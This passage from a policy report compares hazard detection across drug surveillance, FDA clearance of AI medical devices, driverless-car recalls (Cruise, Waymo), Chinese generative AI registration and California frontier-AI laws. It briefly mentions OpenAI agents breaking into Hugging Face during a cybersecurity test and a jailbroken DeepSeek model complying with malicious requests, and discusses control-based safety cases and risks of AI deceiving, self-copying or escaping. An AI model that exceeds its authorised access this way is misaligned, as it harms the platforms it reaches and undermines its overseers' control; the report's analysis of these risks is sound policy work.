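| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the reaction's share of reports for the new drug, divided by its share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

Evans and colleagues counted a drug and a reaction as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and chi-squared was at least 4. The chi-squared test checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. In this example chi-squared is about 45, so the liver failures deserve a closer look.

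Calculating the ratio does not require knowing how many people take the drug. If doctors report only 6% of reactions, but do so evenly, both percentages stay the same and so does the ratio. Reporting is rarely that even. Suppose newspapers write about headaches from the new drug and 600 more people report one. Liver failure now makes up 20 of 1,100 reports, the ratio drops to 1.8, and the signal disappears although the drug is as dangerous as before.

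Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. On inspection, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably caused by the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further study. An authority with trained staff can manage that number. Regulators still use the method. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) names the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) as the measure in EudraVigilance, its database of suspected side effects.

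### A new harm under an old name

To calculate the ratio, someone first has to put every report into a category. A new kind of harm can then go unnoticed in an existing category, as happened for a few days with AstraZeneca's vaccine.

The European Union authorised AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 29 January 2021. On 7 March, Austria stopped using one batch after reports of blood clots. On 10 March, EMA said in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) that the number of clots among vaccinated people was "no higher than that seen in the general population". Only 22 of the 3 million people vaccinated in the European Economic Area had reported one. The comparison was reasonable, but it covered blood clots of every kind, which are common in older people.

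Doctors then noticed an unusual kind of case that the total had hidden. EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events* (2021) records that on 13 March Norway issued an alert about three people aged 30 to 49 who had clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. The combination is odd because people with few platelets usually bleed too easily. Two days later, Germany's vaccine regulator described seven similar cases in younger adults, and its first calculation showed more of these brain clots than chance would explain. EMA's investigators shifted their focus from clots in general to this rare combination.

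The total number of clots still looked unremarkable after that. According to AFMPS, the Belgian medicines agency, EMA had 469 reports of clots from about 20 million vaccinated people by 16 March, fewer than it would have expected without any vaccine. The cases it had reviewed included 18 of the brain clots. The studies EMA cites put their normal rate at anything from 2 to almost 16 per million people a year, so 20 million people would suffer roughly 2 to 12 of them in any two weeks. How unusual the 18 cases looked depended heavily on which background rate one believed, and they were convincing because of the low platelet counts.

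*Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* (2022) notes that the new syndrome had no term in MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators use to code side effects. Once doctors had described the syndrome, statistical analysis quickly confirmed the danger, but a search of the existing categories could easily have missed it.

### Clearing AI devices by comparison

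AI software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device in the United States, so it also needs the FDA's permission, but the burden of proof is much lighter. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) explains that most of these devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an even older device, so a chain of clearances can start from weak evidence. About 78% of the cleared AI devices are for radiology.

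This makes sense for a slightly improved scanner, since a full trial of every new version would delay improvements for little benefit. But the method is poor at catching unlisted hazards because it focuses on the differences between two products. If the old and new software miss the same tumours in the same group of patients, the new software can still be found equivalent.

Many companies offer little further evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that companies had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices when the FDA authorised them. For a quarter, the documents stated explicitly that no such study had been done. Most of the studies were retrospective, and only 2% were randomised trials.

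Software creates a further difficulty because its maker may want to retrain it every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on safety. It can then make those changes without applying again. But the plan includes only tests chosen in advance, so an update can pass them all and still damage an ability that nobody thought to test.

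### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. To the FDA, a recall can be a repair or a software fix as well as a removal from the market. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 events, 109 of them because of wrong diagnoses or measurements.

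About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues conclude that the clearance process may overlook early failures. This is the most likely explanation, although early recalls could also reflect close monitoring. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

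Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff to investigate complaints, so they find more faults. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied an overlapping group of 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices that had a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those that had none. The evidence was weaker after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39% higher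 risk of recall, but plausible values ranged from a 16% lower risk to more than three times the risk.

Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, so many recalls of "AI devices" may have little to do with AI. Problems with how people used a device also seemed to raise the risk of recall, which suggests that some of the trouble starts when hospitals use the software in ways its maker did not expect.

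Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier warnings in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices they found neither a report nor a notice. The search may have missed some because the product names did not match. If it did not, about half of the recalls must have started from something the public databases do not contain, such as a company's own tests or a customer's complaint.

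### Harms that no single report can show

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report any malfunction that would probably kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports this system collected about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. They linked 823 devices to just 943 reports.

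Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this can't be right, because the four most-reported product types in their table add up to only 82%. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports. This is weak evidence of which devices are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each one, and the manufacturers with the most reports may be the most conscientious about reporting.

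The reports are of poor quality. All lack the location of the event, and 73% do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports are classified as deaths, and the family did not blame the device in either case. A system that sends patients' alarms to hospital staff has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that failed to reach the right people.

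Better forms would solve only part of the problem, because some AI failures cannot be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still have been right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to a hundred patients and only 30 are ill, the software is badly wrong, but a doctor who saw only one of those patients could not have known.

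The same applies to software that works worse for one ethnic group or gets worse as a hospital's patients change. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on any new training data and on changes in where and how people use the device. They also want manufacturers to check performance in different groups of patients. The FDA could then find a problem without waiting for an injury, provided the manufacturers check honestly.

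*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found adverse-event reports for only 5.2% of cleared AI devices, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. This low rate is hard to interpret because AI devices may be safer, as expected of software that never touches the patient, or their errors may be harder to see.

### How well approval and surveillance work

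Drug licensing covers a very wide range of hazards, because the company has to show that the whole product is safe, whatever the danger might be. Coverage of AI is narrower because American law defines a medical device by its intended use. Software sold to diagnose heart disease needs clearance, but a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain usually does not.

The time taken to detect harm varies from weeks to years. EMA's investigators identified the vaccine's rare clots within seven weeks of authorisation, while the first safety event for a new American medicine typically came more than four years after approval. The vaccine was unusual because about 20 million people received it within weeks and doctors all over Europe were looking for side effects. The studies measure time from approval, so none of these figures shows the delay after the first injury.

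A licensing authority can withdraw the permission it gave, but it usually prefers to issue a warning. The study by Downing and colleagues suggests this, since only three of its 123 events were withdrawals. On 7 April 2021 EMA's safety committee concluded that the unusual clots should be listed as a very rare side effect of the vaccine, and EMA left it on the market. Action on AI devices can be slow even after a company has announced a recall. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

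The main drawback of licensing is that patients wait for medicines that work. After years of trials, the FDA took a median of 311 days to review the medicines in the study by Downing and colleagues. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half without making them noticeably better. Critics replied that the number was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

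A 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues was more favourable to fast approval. They studied a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. They estimated that faster approvals saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The first number is rough, because the researchers converted economic value into years of life instead of following patients. Still, the comparison suggests that a few months' delay can do more harm than the occasional bad drug. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI devices.

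Surveillance is cheaper, but it can require many studies that find little new. South Korea has required companies to run studies of medicines already on sale, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) reviewed 24 of them. None of the 22 that measured effectiveness clearly contradicted the earlier trials, and several of the safety results amounted to "no significant new information". Acting on a correct warning can also do harm. Several European countries stopped giving AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 while EMA investigated, which spared some people a dangerous clot but left others unprotected during a pandemic.

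## Driverless cars in the United States: permits, crash reports and recalls

Carmakers can sell a new car in the United States without the kind of advance approval that the FDA requires for new medicines. They certify for themselves that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. Those standards are a traditional hazard list covering brakes, headlights, seat belts and dozens of other items, but none of them tests whether software can safely drive a car on its own.

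Three other tools fill part of that gap. California and some other states require permits for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, collects crash reports and can force manufacturers to recall dangerous vehicles.

### How the three tools work

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. To get a DMV permit, a company needs $5 million of insurance and must certify that it has tested its cars in conditions like those in which they will operate. The DMV does not run its own driving test. It can suspend a permit if the cars are not safe for public roads or if the company has misrepresented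 safety information, and neither ground is tied to a particular danger.

NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reports, issued in 2021, applies to about a hundred named companies and covers two kinds of technology. An "automated driving system" does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

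Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a serious crash within five days if the vehicle's driving automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report. A physical impact triggers the duty to report, whatever caused it, so a company need not understand what went wrong or accept blame. An unverified allegation of a crash is enough to start the reporting period. Legislators who want incident reports about frontier AI models have not found a trigger as simple as a collision.

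The recall power is broader still, because federal law protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and NHTSA treats driving software as vehicle equipment. Companies file most recalls themselves, often after NHTSA has started asking questions, but the agency can also order one after an investigation. A software recall is usually an over-the-air update, so the cars may never visit a garage. Even so, NHTSA (2025) told the robotaxi company Waymo in a letter that a manufacturer legally may not sell the defective product or put more of it into commerce until it has applied the remedy, and that it must file eight quarterly progress reports.

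### The Cruise collision

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Then it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

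Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent later found that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. The manoeuvre that dragged the woman was an attempt to move out of traffic, which is usually a reasonable precaution after a minor side collision. San Francisco officials had also complained for months about stalled driverless cars that blocked buses and fire engines.

Road testing would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, and its driverless cars had covered only about five million. By the rule of three, five million miles without such a crash would show only that the rate is below about one in 1.7 million miles. Cruise could have staged the scene in a simulator or with a dummy on a test track, but only if someone had already thought of that scenario.

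The hazard was not strictly new, though, because human drivers have dragged pedestrians under their cars before. A careful driver who has just hit someone knows not to move off, but there seems to have been no test that required the software to do the same.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the early hours of 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. They met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office that day and played them the car's video, but did not mention the dragging. They apparently hoped the officials would see it for themselves, although a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Its first written reports to NHTSA under the crash order also left out the dragging.

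The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and the CPUC stopped Cruise's passenger service. Two days later the company halted driverless operations in every city. On 7 November Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars to install an update that would keep a car still after such a collision.

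The penalties took longer and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA in 2024, and that November it agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back.

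The DMV based the suspension on both the danger and the misrepresentation, so we can't tell what it would have done if Cruise had been frank on the first day. It might have accepted a quick software fix. The case is strong evidence that a permit lets an authority act quickly, but weaker evidence that an authority will do so against an unlisted hazard when the company cooperates.

### Waymo and the school buses

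American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. When Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses in 2025, the hazard was already well known and traffic law had long prohibited the conduct, but no federal vehicle standard required driving software to avoid it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. The report's chronology begins on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring. According to The Robot Report, the Atlanta television station WXIA broadcast a video of another case that month. In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and these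 also recorded Waymo cars doing so.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district that it had updated the software. In its reply, quoted in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the district said five violations had occurred since that assurance. In one case, according to the district's letter in Government Technology, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

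Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. Waymo instead announced a recall on 5 December, when Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations. It had finished installing the software update on 17 November, before it filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

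The violations continued, and a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026. (The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them.) The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and several human drivers then went past. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on with the stop arms still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

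The failure in that incident differed from the one in September. The car correctly stopped, which suggests that the update had some effect, but a person a thousand miles away then overrode the stop. It is unclear whether a software recall can fix a mistake by staff. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes a further violation in Austin on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that NHTSA's published filing marks its own total as confidential but states that most of the incidents came after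 17 November 2025. If that total includes the roughly 14 incidents that Austin recorded before Waymo's assurance, it must be at least 29.

The faulty software was on the road for about three months and its replacement for almost a year, so the fix may have lowered the rate of incidents per mile even though most of them came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which would fit a later improvement, although a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees it and writes the ticket. NHTSA has not decided whether the recall was adequate. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear until 2028.

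### What the crash reports leave out

Companies did not have to include the school-bus violations in crash reports, because the cars hit nothing and the violations were near misses at most. When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, some commenters proposed that companies also report near misses. The agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because this would increase the burden on companies. It added that it also learns of problems from the news and consumer complaints, which is how it learned of the school-bus violations.

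The reports are also a poor guide to which cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Recording equipment also varies. A driverless taxi sends its operator detailed data at once, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. As with medical devices, a high count may therefore partly reflect good reporting. One crash may also appear several times, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same event.

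Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was built for, and the written account of the crash. A researcher looking for a new failure mode would most want these fields. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. NHTSA sees the full text, so the redactions hinder outside researchers more than the regulator.

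The 2025 amendment loosened the crash-reporting rules. Companies now have five days to report the worst crashes, up from one. If a car had only driver assistance, they no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. They can also leave out a crash if another vehicle hit the driverless car, nobody was hurt and the damage was $1,000 or less. This last change mostly removes minor bumps into stationary taxis, but it could also hide a pattern of light rear-end collisions caused by driverless cars braking unnecessarily.

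Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should have tackled underreporting before it cut requirements. NHTSA defended the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, saying that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway and that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Cruise did contact the agency directly, but its meetings with officials show the limits of relying on such contact.

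The reporting thresholds changed in June 2025, so a fall in the number of reports after that date may not reflect a change in safety. In May 2026, NHTSA left the amended order unchanged and again declined to collect mileage, saying that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant for comparing companies. The order lasts three years from April 2025, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

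### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims, which are harder to overlook than minor crashes. It found two claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have produced about 26.

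Waymo employees did much of this research, and outsiders need the company's mileage figures to check it. The results also depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo operates well-maintained cars in a limited number of cities, mostly in good weather, and a fair benchmark has to match those roads and conditions. Police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, so researchers must estimate the number missed. These adjustments could shrink Waymo's advantage, but they seem unlikely to remove a gap as wide as the one in the insurance claims.

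American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific hazard. Cruise had published figures in 2023 that showed fewer crashes than human drivers, but they did not reveal the hazard to the woman who ended up under one of its cars. Illegal passes of school buses do not affect a crash rate until a car hits a child. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, by some estimates tens of millions of times a year, but they make their mistakes independently. Thousands of Waymo cars run the same software, so they may all make the same mistake, although one good update can also correct them all.

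In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo argued that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, an estimate that may well be right but comes from Waymo's own model.

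If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and driverless cars have 80% fewer. Suspending a driverless fleet that covers two million miles a week would cause about six extra injury crashes a week, provided its passengers switched to ordinary cars. A regulator would need a serious hazard to justify that. Granting the Austin district's request would have caused far fewer extra crashes, because it applied only near schools and for a few hours a day.

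### Which tool did the work

The recall power reaches the widest range of hazards. Besides failures around school buses, it has covered Waymo cars that hit chains and gates, a car that encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and cars that drove at speed through freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). No federal standard required driving software to avoid any of these hazards. NHTSA also has less to prove than OSHA does under the general duty clause, because it does not have to show that the industry recognised the danger.

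NHTSA depended heavily on people outside the agency to detect problems. The crash order did produce some leads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records that the agency cited incident reports when it opened the May 2024 Waymo investigation that preceded the recall over chains and gates. But in the school-bus case the evidence came from a television station, bus cameras and Waymo's own monitoring. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA received the petition, which included three links to videos, on 23 September 2026 and opened a review 16 days later, although nobody had reported a crash.

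California responded fastest, using its permit system to take Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads 22 days after the collision. Cruise's recall came 36 days after the collision. In the Waymo case, the federal investigation began 25 days after the first event in the recall report, and the recall came 79 days after that event. Texas had no comparable permit in 2025 and barred its cities from making their own rules, so Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stay away.

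Companies often file a software recall after they have begun or finished the repair. Waymo had installed its school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed the recall, and its recall over chains and gates covered software it had begun replacing in November 2024. The filing is still useful because it commits the company to a claim that it has fixed the defect. NHTSA can check that claim later, as it is now doing with the school buses.

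Crash reporting is cheap. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, costing about $2.4 million in staff time, or roughly $250 each. Permits have greater drawbacks, because a suspension can halt a service that may be preventing injuries, and companies complain about having to satisfy different rules in each state. Federal policy on automated vehicles aims in part to "supplant an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations", which could include the permit rules used to stop Cruise.

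## Registration of generative AI in China and proposals to license frontier models

A company needs a permit to run driverless taxis in California, but it can release a new AI model anywhere in the United States without any authority's approval. In China, most chatbots and other generative AI services, which produce text, images or video on request, must pass a security assessment and be registered with the government before the public can use them. Since 2023, American politicians and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

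### Who has to register in China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, providers must register services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes". That includes almost any public chatbot, since a chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people. The measures exempt models that a company uses only internally, so the rules would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity test.

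Some registration schemes work as licensing, although registration is formally only a filing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay written in 2023 by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gives the American scheme for pesticides as an example. China's scheme for generative AI is another. Provincial and then national officials review the provider's assessment, and the provider cannot open the service to the public until they accept it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also put questions to the models, many of them about politics.

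Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two filings, one for the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and one for the service with the CAC's provincial office. An app that just connects to a registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

The register grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 services and another 955 apps that use registered models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

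### A licence built on 31 risks

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what the security assessment should cover. It names 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes terrorism, pornography and incitement to overthrow the state.

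The provider, or a firm it hires, writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Each risk in the first group, which includes political risks, needs at least 50 questions, and most of the others need at least 20. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate bank has at least 500 questions the service should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. At least 500 more questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, are ones it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. This last test is sensible because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise look safe.

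Because the 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together, a service can pass while failing badly on one risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 20 on age discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A service that got those ten wrong and the rest right would score 99%.

The score cannot reflect a hazard that nobody wrote a question about. Four of the five groups end with a catch-all clause, such as "other" kinds of discrimination, but somebody must still think of the other kind before testing for it. The 2024 technical document that preceded the standard also told providers to watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it set no questions or pass rate for them.

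### What registration has caught and missed

There is little public evidence on how well registration works. The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass, but there seem to be no public figures on how many it rejects or for what reasons. Companies presumably fix some faults while preparing their question banks, and outsiders do not see those either.

Enforcement figures show that many AI products never go through the register. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first stage of a CAC clean-up campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Three months later, the whole register had only 2,200 entries. Even if every registered product had broken the rules, registered products would make up less than a sixth of those the campaign dealt with, unless the CAC counted several products for each entry.

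Other problems arise from how people use a service after release. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes a crackdown in late 2025 on people who used AI to impersonate public figures in live-streamed sales, and on AI-generated content without the required labels. A registered service could have passed every test and still have produced these impersonations. Separate rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. The 31 risks already included harm to mental health, but a test of single answers is unlikely to reveal dependence that develops over months of conversation.

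In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on its tests of a model from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is on the register. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The testers ran a downloaded copy without the filters of DeepSeek's own service, and an American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI. But anyone can download the same copy, and registration does not control how they use it.

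### Safety cases

A licence could instead require the developer to show that the whole system is safe, as a drug company has to do for a new medicine. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator writes the safety case, and the regulator checks it for weaknesses.

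The argument starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a certain chatbot with certain safeguards will not cause a catastrophe. The developer divides this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One might be that the model cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and the evidence might be a trial in which novices try to get such help. A reviewer can reject the argument because the trial was too small, or because the smaller claims do not together prove the main one.

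Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers could argue that a model is safe on four grounds: it is incapable of causing the harm, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to cause harm even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Arguments from incapability are the closest to a hazard list, because the developer has to specify what the model is incapable of. Arguments from control can cover more, because completely isolating a model from the outside world limits the damage from unforeseen hazards as well as known ones.

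A safety case organized by hazard depends on the claim that the developer has found every serious hazard. The only possible evidence for that claim is that competent people searched and found no others, which is much weaker than a test of a known hazard. If the developer misses a hazard, the safety case will contain no argument about it for a reviewer to reject. Unlisted hazards can also arise later, when the developer updates the model or customers use it in a setting the case did not cover.

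Even a hazard that has been listed can be misjudged. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, which listed a fire in that part of it but rated one improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and should try to show that it is dangerous instead. A licensing authority could require this, but it would need people able to judge whether the attempt was serious.

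### What California has enacted

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

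Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state designates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, which may charge a market rate but cannot tie the fee to the result. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

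An early version of the bill was closer to a licence. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. To qualify, these bodies needed a plan for named dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. A certificate earned by passing tests for those dangers could have helped a developer defend itself in a case about a different one. The law as enacted drops the list and refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model". This wording covers a very wide range of risks, but the law does not apply to developers that decline to take part.

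Another law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

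### What California may do next

Nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* in response to the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The order brought the deadline for SB 813's criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027 and required state officials to consult experts and recommend changes to the law.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

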